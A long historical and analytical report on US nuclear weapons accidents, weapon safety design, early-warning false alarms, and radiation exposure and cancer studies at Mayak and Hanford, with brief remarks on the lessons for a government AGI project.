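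The bomber was near Thule because the base had a radar for detecting Soviet missiles. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. But a bomber crashing into the radar could also have looked like an attack. Scott Sagan examines this danger in his study of nuclear command. Within days of the accident, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered nuclear weapons removed from the alert flights, and the airborne alert ended that year. The Defense Department cited the accidents, the cost of the flights, and the arrival of long-range missiles that could survive an attack.

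In September 1980, a repairman dropped a heavy wrench socket in the silo of a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas. The socket bounced off the structure below and tore open a fuel tank. The Air Force evacuated the area, but about eight and a half hours later the fuel vapor exploded, killing one member of a response team and injuring 21 other people. The blast blew off the silo's 740-ton door and threw the 9-megaton warhead about 600 feet. The warhead did not detonate or leak radioactive material.

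A Titan II needed constant maintenance, which involved toxic and explosive liquids, and dropping a tool is an ordinary mistake in such work. Before the Damascus accident, the Air Force had disclosed 125 accidents at Titan sites between 1975 and 1979, and a leak in Kansas had killed two airmen in 1978. The safeguards inside the warhead worked at Damascus, even though those around the missile failed.

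### How close the Goldsboro bomb came

Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, reviewed the Goldsboro accident in a 1969 memo that stayed secret until Schlosser obtained it and the *Guardian* published it in 2013. Jones wrote that three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms had failed and that a short circuit could easily have bypassed the fourth, according to Live Science's *US Air Force Almost Detonated Atomic Bomb Over North Carolina*. He wrote that the country had depended on "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" (quoted in KVPR, 2013).

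Jones concluded that the Mark 39 was not safe enough for airborne alert in a B-52, as Lincoln Daily News (2013) reported. He added in a footnote that the same was true of the bombs the Strategic Air Command had in 1969, according to a mailing-list post, *USAF Nuclear Accidents prior to 1967*. McNamara privately told officials in 1963 that only the failure of two wires to cross had prevented a nuclear explosion.

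The same facts can also be read in a more reassuring way. Sandia's investigators reported in 1961 that the switch had prevented a detonation, as it was designed to do. Breaking Defense (2013) responded to the *Guardian* story by urging people to be rational about the risks. Some public claims were also exaggerated. The Center for Defense Information gave each bomb a yield of 24 megatons, six times the real figure. Even experts can misread the technical reports, as the National Security Archive did when it at first named the wrong bomb as the one that had come closest to detonating.

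Everyone in this dispute accepts that the switch was open and that most of the other steps had taken place, but they disagree about how likely the switch was to fail as the aircraft broke up. Schlosser says that inspectors later found defects in identical switches. The second Goldsboro bomb is also evidence, because the crash moved its switch to "armed," which only the crew was supposed to do, although that switch was too damaged to conduct electricity.

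These facts do not give a reliable probability, but they make one in a million hard to believe, because the last switch would have had to block the current in almost every crash of this kind. If the switch's real failure rate was one in a hundred, the chance of a 4-megaton explosion in North Carolina that night was also about one in a hundred.

### Safer weapons

A nuclear weapon can detonate by accident in two main ways. In the first, a bullet, fire or impact sets off the conventional explosive around the core. This explosive normally has to go off at many points at once to squeeze the core evenly. If it goes off at only one point, it should blow the core apart before much of a chain reaction can develop. A weapon that meets this requirement is "one-point safe." The American standard allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that such an accident would produce a nuclear yield greater than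 four pounds of TNT.

Weapons have to be designed for one-point safety, so that a detonation starting at a single point gives no nuclear yield. In December 1957, engineers in Nevada set off a test device at a single point and got a nuclear yield of about 500 tons of TNT. After tests like this, the laboratories changed their designs. In November 1958, a bomber caught fire on takeoff and crashed at Dyess Air Force Base in Texas, and its bomb had a one-point detonation. The blast left a crater 35 feet wide but gave no nuclear yield, which was some evidence that one-point safety could work.

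The other way an accident could set off a bomb is electrical, and one-point safety does not protect against it. Wellerstein explains that a fire could melt solder and connect the batteries to the firing circuit. The bomb would then set off its explosive at every point, as it would over a target, and could give its full yield.

In March 1968, two months after the Thule accident, Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy matters, set new limits on the risk of accidental detonation. In normal storage and operation, the chance had to be below one in a billion over the lifetime of each weapon. In an accident such as a fire or a crash, it had to be below one in a million. Earlier standards had also used one in a million, but often did not specify whether it applied to one weapon or the whole arsenal, or to one year or many.

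The National Security Archive describes the 1968 standard differently, as a limit of one in a million per year for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons. The two versions roughly agree. If a weapon lasts ten years, a limit of one in a billion over its lifetime is one in ten billion per year, or one in a million per year for 10,000 weapons. The official list has about one accident a year, so a limit of one in a million per accident gives about the same annual figure.

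Meeting these limits required new designs. Stan Spray's group at Sandia burned, crushed and bent weapon parts to see how they failed. Circuit boards normally block electricity, but charred ones sometimes began to conduct it. Melted solder could flow back and reconnect a circuit it was supposed to break. In many weapons, the arming wires and the safety wires also ran through the same junction, so current could jump from one to the other.

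The engineers responded by putting the parts that fire the detonators behind an electrical barrier. Current can get in only through switches called strong links, which are sturdy enough to stay open in a severe accident. One strong link closes only after receiving a long, unusual pattern of electrical pulses that stray current is very unlikely to produce. Another may close only in response to the motion of a real flight, such as a missile's acceleration.

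No barrier can survive unlimited heat, so the weapon also has a weak link, a part that it needs to detonate and that fails early. In a fire, for example, a capacitor might fail permanently at a temperature that the strong links can still withstand. By the time its barrier fails, the bomb should be unable to detonate. At Goldsboro, the forces that tore the aircraft apart also carried out most of the arming steps. A strong link would have needed a signal that those forces could not easily produce.

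Insensitive explosive makes an accident less likely to scatter plutonium because it is very hard to set off by fire or impact. If the bombs at Palomares had contained it, they would probably have broken open without exploding. But it releases less energy per gram, so a weapon needs more of it and has to be larger or heavier. This is a serious drawback on a missile, and the Navy's Trident warheads still use conventional explosive.

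### Sixteen years from warning to ban

Sandia's new designs reached the stockpile slowly. In 1974, Sandia vice president Glenn Fowler signed a letter arguing that seven types of weapon carried by aircraft had to be retired or refitted. The replies were "mostly delaying actions", according to a history by Stevens published by the National Security Archive (2022). When Sandia engineers showed officials a board covered with burned and crushed weapon parts, some took it as an attack on their management and reacted furiously.

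Military needs were part of the reason. Schlosser describes an "always/never" dilemma, in which a weapon must always work when the president orders it to and never detonate otherwise. Meeting one requirement can make the other harder to meet. After a bomber accidentally dropped a bomb on a family's garden in South Carolina in 1958, for example, the Air Force ordered crews to lock bombs in place. This prevented accidental drops but made a crash more dangerous, because the crew could no longer release the bomb as easily. Sandia also designed a "supersafe" bomb that would not scatter plutonium even after a fall from 40,000 feet. It would have weighed three or four times as much as most hydrogen bombs, and the government never built it.

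A review in the mid-1970s found that for some kinds of accident, nobody could predict when a weapon would detonate or even say how unsafe it was. This could have been an argument for replacing the whole stockpile. But senior officials used the fact that no weapon had ever detonated by accident as an excuse to order more studies and improve safety gradually as new weapons arrived.

Sandia then identified four weapons that needed "time urgent" attention: the B28 and B53 bombs, the Genie air-to-air missile and the Army's Nike-Hercules missile. Bombs of the B28 type, earlier called the Mark 28, had burned at Lakenheath and broken open at Palomares and Thule. The warhead at Damascus was a missile version of the B53. The Defense Department accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979, but a Sandia review completed in 1987 still listed all four weapons as a concern.

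Meanwhile, bombers on the ground stayed loaded and ready for takeoff. On September 15, 1980, four days before the explosion at Damascus, a B-52 with B28 bombs and short-range attack missiles (SRAMs) caught fire at Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota. The fire burned for hours, but a strong wind blew the flames away from the weapons. No weapon burned, so this near miss is not among the 32 accidents.

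The first weapon with strong and weak links entered the stockpile in 1977. When a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell reviewed weapons safety for Congress in 1990, only about half the stockpile had these links, and about a quarter had insensitive explosive.

Outside pressure finally led to action on the SRAM problem. Peurifoy explained the dangers to Senator John Glenn when Glenn visited Sandia in April 1989. The directors of the weapons laboratories later testified before Congress, and the *Washington Post* reported on the missile's safety. By the end of 1990, sixteen years after Fowler's letter and almost thirty after Goldsboro, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had permanently banned the Air Force from loading SRAMs on alert bombers in peacetime.

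The delay is more troubling than the original design mistakes, and it looks like a failure of self-regulation more than of engineering. Engineers in the 1950s had little experience with sealed-pit weapons in crashes, but by 1974 the government's own experts had identified the problem and knew how to reduce it. Sandia could recommend changes but could not take a weapon off a bomber. The Defense Department could, but it had to give up some readiness each time.

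### What zero detonations can show

Officials who pointed to the lack of accidental nuclear detonations were relying on a very small sample. If each of the 32 official accidents had the same chance *p* of causing one, the chance of no detonations was (1 − *p*)³², which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.09. At 95 percent confidence, the record rules out only a chance above about 9 percent per accident.

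The accidents were not really alike, and half of them involved no complete weapon with its core in place. If those are left out, the limit rises to 17 percent. The same calculation shows how many accidents it would take to support a stronger claim:

| Similar accidents without a detonation | Highest chance per accident at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 16 (official accidents, leaving out those without a complete weapon) | 17 percent |
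| 32 (all official accidents) | 9 percent |
| 1,200 (weapons in Sandia's study) | 0.25 percent |
| 3 million | One in a million |

At the official rate of about one accident a year, confirming Walske's limit this way would take three million years. Most of the mishaps involving the 1,200 weapons in Sandia's study had little in common with a crash, so they limit the estimated risk much less than their number suggests. Engineers can learn almost nothing about what a burning bomber would do to a warhead from one that falls four feet off a truck. When Stevens went through the reports around 1968, he found 23 weapons that had been directly exposed to fire. None had detonated, but this is still compatible with a detonation chance of about 12 percent per fire.

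Estimating the risk per weapon-year instead of per accident does not narrow the estimate much. Declassified stockpile figures suggest that the United States has accumulated about a million weapon-years since 1945. The absence of accidental detonations over that period is compatible with a true rate of up to three per million weapon-years. For an arsenal of 30,000 weapons, about the size of the American one in the late 1960s, that would mean up to a 9 percent chance of an accidental detonation every year.

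The true risk may have been far below these upper limits. We would also expect zero detonations if the chance per accident were one in a billion. Engineers could not tell a very safe weapon from a fairly dangerous one by the count alone, so they had to look at how individual parts failed.

A risk estimate can be badly wrong if it treats a bomb's safety mechanisms as independent. If a bomb has four mechanisms that each fail in one crash out of a hundred, and the failures are independent, all four will fail together once in 100 million crashes. But if the same crash tends to defeat three of them, as happened at Goldsboro, the bomb's safety depends almost entirely on the fourth, and the risk is closer to one in a hundred. The Joint Chiefs, who were confident in four separate controls, could therefore have underestimated the risk by a factor of a million, even if each control was as reliable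 as they thought.

### Three false alarms

An error in the systems that warn of an attack could also start a nuclear war. On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American air defense headquarters in Colorado, the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without the president. Officers contacted the radar and satellite crews, who saw no missiles, and concluded within about six minutes that the alarm was false. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system. The military later built a separate facility for such tests.

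On June 3, 1980, the Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles coming from submarines, and then 220. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing and did not match those at other command posts, and the radars and satellites showed no missiles. A fault had caused the false alarm, and it caused another three days later.

A faulty computer chip worth 46 cents caused the false alarm. To check its communications lines, the headquarters constantly sent out messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Engineers then changed the test messages so they no longer resembled a warning, and added a check for transmission errors.

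The Soviet alarm came on September 26, 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. At a command center south of Moscow, a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He doubted that the United States would begin a war with only five missiles and did not fully trust the new system. Soviet radars could not confirm or rule out an attack until several minutes later. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket flames.

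Americans read about the two US false alarms within days. The Soviet false alarm did not become public until the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Until then, the published record made the Soviet side look safer, as it had with criticality accidents.

In both American alarms, officers could compare the computers' warnings with data from separate sensors. Petrov had much less information, and another officer might have passed the warning up as genuine. That would not necessarily have led to war. The radars would soon have shown no missiles, and his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond, although they would have had only minutes to check the warning.

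All these events were errors in operating weapons. Their frequency depended on choices that a development laboratory does not have to make, such as keeping armed bombers in the air or planning to launch before enemy missiles land. The rate of bomber crashes is therefore weak evidence about how safely a government would develop AGI. The criticality accidents at Los Alamos are a closer comparison because they happened to people who were still building and testing something new.

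The line between development and operation is less clear for AI, however. The Genesis Mission is meant to produce agents that automate research, and an AGI project would probably use its own models the same way, whereas a bomb cannot help design the next bomb. The project's developers would then be operating a powerful system every day while still testing it. The 1979 alarm, in which a simulation entered a live system, is more relevant here than a plane crash.

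An AGI project could also have the same split as Sandia and the Air Force if a laboratory built the models and a military command used them. After a warhead fell 75 feet down a missile silo in South Dakota in 1964, Sandia's investigators concluded that a careless recovery could have had serious consequences. They recommended that the laboratories respond to the first sign of trouble with a weapon, whether or not the military asked for help. An AGI project would need a similar rule for its designers, who might otherwise never hear about malfunctions that the users considered minor.

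## Contamination and health studies: Mayak, Kyshtym and Hanford

Making plutonium exposed far more people to radiation than accidents with finished weapons did. The main Soviet plutonium plant, Mayak, and its American counterpart, Hanford, were both started in a similar hurry, but they had different operators and very different governments. Comparing them helps separate the effect of haste from the effects of the political system and the operator, although two sites are too few for a firm conclusion.

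### Haste inside Mayak

Mayak's first reactor was a stack of graphite with more than a thousand vertical tubes. The tubes held aluminum-coated uranium slugs, and water flowed past the slugs to cool them. At its planned power of 100 megawatts, the reactor could make about 100 grams of plutonium a day, or six kilograms in two months. Workers dissolved the irradiated slugs in acid at a second plant and turned the plutonium into metal at a third. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009) dates the first plutonium concentrate to February 1949 and the first weapons-grade plutonium to that August, the month of the first Soviet bomb test.

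The reactor started in June 1948, and within months its aluminum tubes were corroding and leaking. In January 1949 managers shut it down to replace them. Workers normally emptied a tube by dropping its uranium slugs into a pool underneath, but this damaged many of them, and the Soviet Union did not have enough uranium for a second load. So workers spent more than a month pulling some 39,000 intensely radioactive slugs out through the top of the reactor, inspecting them, and saving the good ones to put back. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb program, helped sort them.

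Workers at the reactor received an average of more than 90 rem (0.9 sieverts) in 1949, about three times the yearly limit Mayak had adopted in 1948. In the chemical plant, the average rose above 110 rem in 1951. Mayak's doctors began seeing patients with falling blood counts, exhaustion and, in worse cases, damage to the nervous system. They diagnosed more than 1,500 workers with what they called chronic radiation sickness, which developed over months or years of exposure, usually after a total dose of at least 1 gray. Acute radiation sickness, which follows a single large dose, was much rarer. *Dose rate effect on mortality from ischemic heart disease*, a study of 22,377 Mayak workers, excludes 43 who had it.

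Some of this came from ignorance. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models*, a paper on the statistics of the Mayak data, attributes the high exposures to inadequate knowledge of radioactive materials. Plutonium dust, for example, barely registers on a film badge but can irradiate the lungs for decades. *The effects of chronic diseases on plutonium urinary excretion in former workers* reports that workers inhaled large amounts of plutonium between 1948 and 1958 and much less once the plant improved its hygiene. But ignorance can't explain why managers kept exceeding their own limit on external radiation, which they could measure. They needed plutonium quickly and had little spare uranium or equipment.

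External doses fell steadily as the plant matured. Sokolnikov, Preston and colleagues (2015), in *Radiation Effects on Mortality from Solid Cancers*, give the average career dose by the year in which people started work:

| Hired | Workers | Average external dose (milligrays) |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–53 | 9,213 | 690 |
| 1954–58 | 4,221 | 349 |
| 1959–63 | 4,378 | 162 |
| 1964–72 | 3,675 | 88 |
| 1973–82 | 4,270 | 59 |

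Mayak went on making plutonium for weapons until 1987, so it did not achieve this twelvefold reduction by giving up production.

### The river, the tank and the lake

Mayak did not have enough tanks for the liquid waste from chemical separation, and in 1949 it began discharging much of it into the Techa, a small river that supplied villages with drinking water. By 1956 it had released over 100 petabecquerels (PBq, a million billion becquerels each), or roughly 2.7 million curies. Standring and colleagues estimate that Mayak released about 98 percent of this between December 1949 and November 1951, an average of some 3,600 curies a day. In 1950, 23,500 people lived in the 41 villages downstream.

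The most troublesome component was strontium-90, which the body stores in bone much as it stores calcium. Its half-life is about 29 years, so strontium absorbed in 1950 was still irradiating bone marrow decades later.

The authorities reacted slowly. *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies* (Shishkina, Napier and colleagues, 2023) reports that officials banned the use of river water at Metlino, 7 kilometers downstream, in August 1951 but did not move the villagers until 1956. The other riverside villages got wells in 1953 and 1954, by which time residents had taken in nearly all the strontium they ever would. About 7,500 people eventually had to leave their homes, after they had already received most of their radiation dose. Their average doses ranged from 35 to 1,700 millisieverts, depending on the village.

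Mayak protected the river partly by sending much of its waste to Lake Karachay, a small lake with no outlet, starting in late 1951. It later stored its most concentrated waste in new steel tanks, but both storage methods failed.

Concentrated waste heats itself through radioactive decay, so the tanks stood in concrete pits with cooling water flowing around them. Mayak's separation process used sodium acetate, so the waste contained acetate, which can burn, and it also held large amounts of nitrate, which supplies oxygen. The mixture is safe while it stays wet and cool. In one tank the cooling failed, and operators could tell little about what was happening inside because the plant's instruments were poor. The water evaporated, and the dry salts heated up to more than 300 degrees Celsius. On September 29, 1957, they exploded with a force usually put at tens of tons of TNT and threw off a concrete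 lid weighing about 160 tons.

The explosion became known as the Kyshtym disaster, after a nearby town, because Mayak's own city was not on Soviet maps. The Soviet government did not publicly acknowledge the explosion until 1989. The tank lost about 740 PBq, and about 90 percent of that fell close by. The wind carried the remaining 74 PBq north-northeast and left a contaminated strip about 300 kilometers long and 30 to 50 kilometers wide. Published figures for the release differ by a factor of ten because some cover the whole release and others cover only the part the wind carried away.

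According to Standring and colleagues, the contaminated area covered 15,000 to 20,000 square kilometers and had 270,000 inhabitants, although only about 100 square kilometers were seriously hazardous. The authorities evacuated about 10,200 people. The 1,054 residents of the three nearest villages left within about ten days, but many others stayed for months or more than a year. The average bone marrow dose in those three villages was 570 millisieverts. The claim, common in popular accounts, that at least 200 people died of radiation sickness is hard to reconcile with these doses, since even 4 grays received all at once kills only about half of untreated people. This argument is weaker for the soldiers and prisoners who cleaned up the site, because their doses are much less certain.

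In the spring of 1967, after a drought, wind blew dried sediment from the shores of Lake Karachay up to 75 kilometers away. Standring and colleagues estimate that 22 terabecquerels (about 600 curies) settled over 1,800 square kilometers. The 4,800 people living closest to the lake received an average external dose of 13 millisieverts, about five years of natural background radiation. Some popular accounts put the release at 5 million curies, more than 8,000 times as much. Spread over the same area, that would have left an average of over 100 million becquerels per square meter, but the highest cesium levels that Standring and colleagues report are at most 765,000 becquerels per square meter.

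Workers spent decades filling in the lake. Its waste has also seeped into the groundwater, where a contaminated plume was spreading at 80 to 100 meters a year.

### Cancer among the workers

Mayak's records later became one of the main sources of evidence on the effects of low doses of radiation received over many years. Most of what specialists know about radiation and cancer comes from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, who received their doses in an instant.

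Researchers usually report the result as an excess relative risk, which is the increase in the cancer rate divided by the rate without radiation. If the excess relative risk is *β* per gray, a dose of *d* grays multiplies a person's normal risk by 1 + *βd*. Sokolnikov and colleagues followed 25,757 workers hired between 1948 and 1982 and found 1,825 deaths from solid cancers outside the lung, liver and bones. They excluded those three organs because plutonium collects there, making the effect of external radiation hard to isolate. For the cancers they included, *β* was 0.16 per gray, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.26. A worker with the average dose of the earliest group, 0.69 grays, therefore had a risk of dying from one of these cancers about 11 percent above normal. At the average dose of the whole workforce, the estimate implies that external radiation caused very roughly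 100 of the 1,825 deaths.

Film badges provided about 80 percent of the yearly dose readings. Researchers reconstructed the rest from work histories, and 70 percent of workers had at least one reconstructed year. For plutonium, they used the amount in a worker's urine to estimate the amount in the body, and from that the dose to each organ. Only 27 percent of the workers ever had a urine test. Some were tested because doctors already suspected they were ill, which would make plutonium look more dangerous than it was. Sokolnikov and colleagues therefore counted workers as untested until two years after their first test.

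Plutonium did much more damage to the organs where it collects. *Effects of Occupational Exposures on Cancer Mortality in the Mayak Worker Cohort* (Preston 2024) reports 11 liver cancer deaths among workers whose livers had received more than 5 grays from plutonium, or one for every 38 years of observation. Workers with no plutonium exposure had one for every 15,000 years. These figures are not adjusted for age, but age could hardly explain a nearly 400-fold difference.

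The estimates for lung cancer have been less stable. Sokolnikov and Preston (2024), in *30 Years of International Collaboration on Cancer Risk Estimation*, list an excess relative risk from plutonium of 7.4 per gray for men and 24 for women in a 2013 analysis, and of 3.5 and 8.9 in a 2021 analysis. Between the two, researchers revised the plutonium doses, included more deaths and adjusted better for smoking. Plutonium clearly raises the risk of lung cancer, but the estimated size of that risk depends heavily on a model of what happened inside people's lungs half a century ago.

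### Cancer along the river

Villagers did not wear radiation badges, so Shishkina and colleagues estimated their doses, starting with measurements of strontium-90 in people's bodies and teeth and in river water and milk. They combined these with records of where each person had lived, how much water and milk people of each age drank, and how the mixture of radioactive substances changed as it moved downstream. They then added doses from external radiation on the riverbanks and, for people under the 1957 plume, doses from the ground and contaminated food.

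Many of the inputs were uncertain, so the computer calculated each person's dose 1,500 times with different plausible values. Some errors affect only one person, as when a man drank more river water than his neighbors. Others affect a whole village, such as a wrong figure for the radioactivity in its water, and adding more villagers to a study does not average these out. For a typical person, the stomach dose could easily have been five times higher or lower than the best estimate.

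Even so, the studies found an effect. *Mortality and Cancer Incidence in the Techa River and 1957 Accident Cohorts* (Preston 2024) covered 47,950 people exposed to radiation from the river, the explosion or both, 3,783 of whom had died of solid cancers. The average dose was only 37 milligrays. The excess relative risk was 0.06 per 100 milligrays, with a 95 percent interval of 0.018 to 0.107. That would mean radiation caused around 80 of the 3,783 deaths, with a range of about 25 to 145.

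The next table shows the main results on the same scale. The figure for new cancer cases comes from *Solid Cancer Incidence in the Techa River Incidence Cohort*, and the figure for Western nuclear workers comes from *Radiation dose rate effects*, a review of studies of slow exposure.

| Group | Outcome | Excess relative risk per gray | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayak workers | Deaths from solid cancers other than lung, liver and bone | 0.16 | 0.07 to 0.26 |
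| Techa and 1957 accident residents | Deaths from solid cancers | 0.6 | 0.18 to 1.07 |
| Techa residents | New cases of solid cancer | 0.77 | 0.13 to 1.5 |
| French, British and American nuclear workers | Deaths from solid cancers | 0.29 | 0.03 to 0.58 |

The villagers' estimated risk per gray is almost four times the Mayak workers', but the intervals overlap, and the estimates aren't directly comparable because the villagers included children and their figure covers lung and liver cancer. All the intervals in the table lie above zero, so slow exposure very likely causes some cancer, but the intervals are wide, so how much it causes is still quite uncertain.

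Results for single organs are weaker still. *Radiogenic Risk of Lung Cancer Development in the Southern Urals Populations* (Silkin and Krestinina, 2025) estimated an excess relative risk for lung cancer of 0.13 per gray in exposed residents, with an interval from −0.56 to 1.07. The interval is compatible with both no effect and a doubling of the risk at 1 gray.

Politics has made further progress harder. The US Department of Energy had helped fund this research since 1994 but ended its support after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl (2025), in *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals*, report that many results have yet to be published. Russian researchers have continued on their own, and *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system*, a 2026 paper on Mayak workers, includes follow-up to the end of 2018 for those who stayed in the city. A Russian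 privacy law has made it impossible to keep tracing those who moved away.

### What the cohorts leave out

These studies estimate risks for groups. None can show whether radiation caused a particular person's cancer, because a tumor from plutonium usually looks like any other. The studies also leave out some of the people most likely to have suffered. The worker cohort comes from the personnel files of the main plants and two supporting ones, so it excludes the prisoners and soldiers who built Mayak and cleaned up after the explosion. The combined cohort of residents excludes children born after the releases began. About a third of its members moved away or disappeared from the records.

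The roughly 200 cancer deaths implied by the two calculations above are only part of Mayak's toll. They exclude workers' deaths from lung, liver and bone cancer, where plutonium had its strongest effects. Mayak also caused harm that a count of cancer deaths leaves out. Chronic radiation sickness made many workers ill without necessarily killing them, and thousands of villagers lost their homes and land.

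### Hanford's iodine

Hanford's largest known exposure of the public came from airborne iodine-131, which escaped up the chimney when workers dissolved irradiated fuel. The iodine settled on pasture, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk. The federally funded Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project retraced this route to estimate the doses people near the site had received. Its researchers calculated how much iodine each batch of fuel contained, how much had decayed before workers dissolved it, and how much escaped. They then used weather records to work out roughly where the iodine went.

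Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so six months of cooling leaves less than one part in a million. At first Hanford waited only a few days. The National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions*, from a review of the dose reconstruction, attributes the short wait to the urgency of recovering plutonium and says the plant later extended cooling to about six months.

The plant released about 740,000 curies of iodine-131 in total, most of it very early:

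| Period | Iodine-131 released (curies) |
|---|---|
| 1945 | About 555,000 |
| December 1944, 1946 and 1947 together | About 130,000 |
| After 1947 | About 55,000 |

The National Academies' *Objectives and Goals of HEDR* puts Hanford's iodine-131 releases in the first three years at 685,000 curies. By comparison, the 1979 Three Mile Island accident released 15 curies, according to *CD Summary*, an Oregon public health newsletter. Among children, those up to five years old in Adams, Benton and Franklin counties received the highest doses, according to *More About the Hanford I-131 Releases*, by the federal health agency ATSDR.

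Hanford could have avoided most of these releases while losing little plutonium. If a plant lets its fuel cool for three months instead of a few days, the first delivery arrives three months late, but after that plutonium comes out at the same rate. The plant also needs more storage space and has more uranium tied up in waiting fuel. In early 1945 the government would not accept the delay because it wanted a bomb before the war ended. After the war it had more time, and the releases fell.

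One later release was deliberate. After the first Soviet bomb test, the US Air Force wanted to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants from the air. On the night of December 2, 1949, Hanford dissolved about a ton of fuel that had cooled for only sixteen days, with its exhaust scrubbers turned off. The experiment released around 8,000 curies of iodine-131. It became known as the Green Run because specialists call fresh fuel "green". The weather was worse than the planners had hoped, and more iodine fell nearby than they expected. Residents did not learn about it until 1986. The Green Run is Hanford's most notorious release, but it accounted for only about 1 percent of the iodine-131 that Hanford released, while ordinary production in 1945 released roughly seventy times as much as the Green Run.

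### The thyroid study

Iodine collects in the thyroid, so Congress ordered a study of thyroid disease near Hanford. Davis, Kopecky and colleagues (2002), in *Hanford Thyroid Disease Study Final Report*, examined about 3,440 people born near the site between 1940 and 1946. They asked parents where each child had lived and how much milk the child had drunk, then used the dose reconstruction to estimate thyroid doses, which averaged about 170 milligrays. Thyroid disease was about as common among people with high estimated doses as among those with low ones, and the researchers found no statistically significant link between dose and any of the diseases they studied.

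The *HTDS Guide* from the CDC, the federal agency that paid for the study, says that this does not prove that Hanford's radiation had no effect, but that any increase was probably too small to observe. A little more caution is warranted, because only about twenty participants had thyroid cancer, which limited the study's power to detect a rise in that disease. Parents also had to remember how much milk their child drank some forty years earlier, and errors of this kind usually weaken the apparent link between dose and disease. Researchers who studied children exposed to iodine from the Nevada bomb tests did find more thyroid tumors at higher doses.

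The result still puts a rough limit on the harm, because the study would probably have found a large epidemic of thyroid disease among local children if Hanford had caused one. The Techa studies detected an effect at a lower average dose, but they covered fourteen times as many people and included thousands of cancer deaths. The Hanford result therefore can't show that people near the site were less sensitive to radiation than people along the Techa, or that the iodine was harmless.

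### DuPont's margins

DuPont, which designed and built Hanford, had made explosives since 1802 and was used to planning for explosions. It placed the reactors miles apart, and the chemical plants miles from the reactors and from each other, so that a disaster at one would not destroy the rest. The reactors had backup pumps and several independent ways of stopping the chain reaction. Chemical separation took place in long concrete buildings with walls several feet thick, where operators moved equipment with cranes and watched through periscopes. At Mayak, workers often had to repair contaminated equipment by hand, which is partly why their doses were so high.

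DuPont's best-known margin was in the reactor core, where its engineers added 504 fuel tubes to the 1,500 the physicists had asked for, in case the calculations were wrong. In September 1944, the first reactor started up but shut down within about a day because fission had produced xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that it pushed *k* below 1. The physicists had not expected this. Once workers loaded fuel into the extra tubes, the reactor could overcome the xenon and run at full power. Some of the scientists had thought DuPont was too slow and conservative, but without the extra tubes Hanford might have lost many months.

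With a one-dollar fee and the government covering its liability, DuPont had no financial reason to be so careful. Its caution seems to have come from its engineering habits and concern for its reputation.

This caution did little to protect the people downwind. DuPont ran Hanford until September 1946, including during the peak year for iodine releases. It could choose the number of tubes, but the Army decided how soon it needed the plutonium. DuPont also stored its most dangerous waste in underground steel tanks, which kept it out of the Columbia River. The tanks were only meant to be temporary, and dozens of Hanford's early ones later leaked. A careful contractor could prevent a reactor accident, but it had less influence over harm that its customer was willing to accept.

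### Were the two sites alike?

The historian Kate Brown argues in her book *Plutopia* that Hanford and Mayak had much in common. Both governments built comfortable towns for the plutonium workers, with good housing, shops and schools, and kept the hazards secret. Residents "gave up their civil and biological rights for consumer rights," she says in Carnegie Council's *Plutopia* (2017), an interview about the book. Prisoners, soldiers or temporary workers who lived elsewhere often did the more dangerous jobs. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, notes that residents of Ozersk, the city beside Mayak, voted to keep their fences and guards even after the Soviet Union collapsed.

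This part of her argument holds up well, and other historians have described the two places similarly. *Plutonium Towns in the Cold War* (Hamblin, 2014) calls both sources of pride and also places of contamination, discrimination and government cover-ups. Her argument also helps explain why people who lived so close to the danger rarely protested.

The comparison is much weaker for the amount of harm. According to the Carnegie Council, each plant released almost four times as much radiation as Chernobyl. But Mayak's three best-known releases total about 840 PBq, around a sixth of what Chernobyl put into the air, excluding inert gases. Mayak's total is much higher only if it includes the waste in Lake Karachay and other liquid waste. At Hanford, the largest item would be the roughly 110 million curies that the reactors' cooling water carried into the Columbia River, most of which decayed within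 hours or days.

Since curies are a poor guide to harm, doses give a better comparison:

| | Mayak | Hanford |
|---|---|---|
| Average external dose of workers | 354 milligrays | About 17 milligrays (all US nuclear workers in an international study) |
| Chronic radiation sickness | More than 1,500 workers | No comparable outbreak |
| Main exposure of the public | River water, contaminated ground and food | Iodine in milk |
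| People evacuated because of contamination | About 17,700 | None |
| Excess cancer in studies of residents | Yes | None detected for the thyroid |

The American figure for workers comes from *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality* and covers many sites and later decades, so it probably understates the doses Hanford's first workers received. But even the Mayak workers hired after 1972 averaged 59 milligrays, more than three times the American figure. *Correction of confidence intervals* also describes doses at Mayak as substantially larger than those at Hanford.

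Brown could reply that these studies rely on doses calculated from the plants' own records, and that weapons agencies paid for some of the research. Those are fair reasons to distrust small differences, but they are less convincing for large ones. The US Department of Energy helped pay for the studies that found excess cancer around Mayak, and a twentyfold difference in average dose would be hard to explain by poor record-keeping.

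Urgency best explains the timing of the harm. Hanford's iodine releases peaked in the last year of the war, and most of Mayak's discharges into the Techa came in the first two years of full operation. Both plants later made more plutonium while releasing less. But urgency fell as experience grew, and the record can't fully separate their effects. The iodine releases are the clearest evidence for urgency, because managers already understood the simple physics of cooling. Haste also continued after the first bomb, since the worst pollution of the Techa came after the Soviet test of August 1949.

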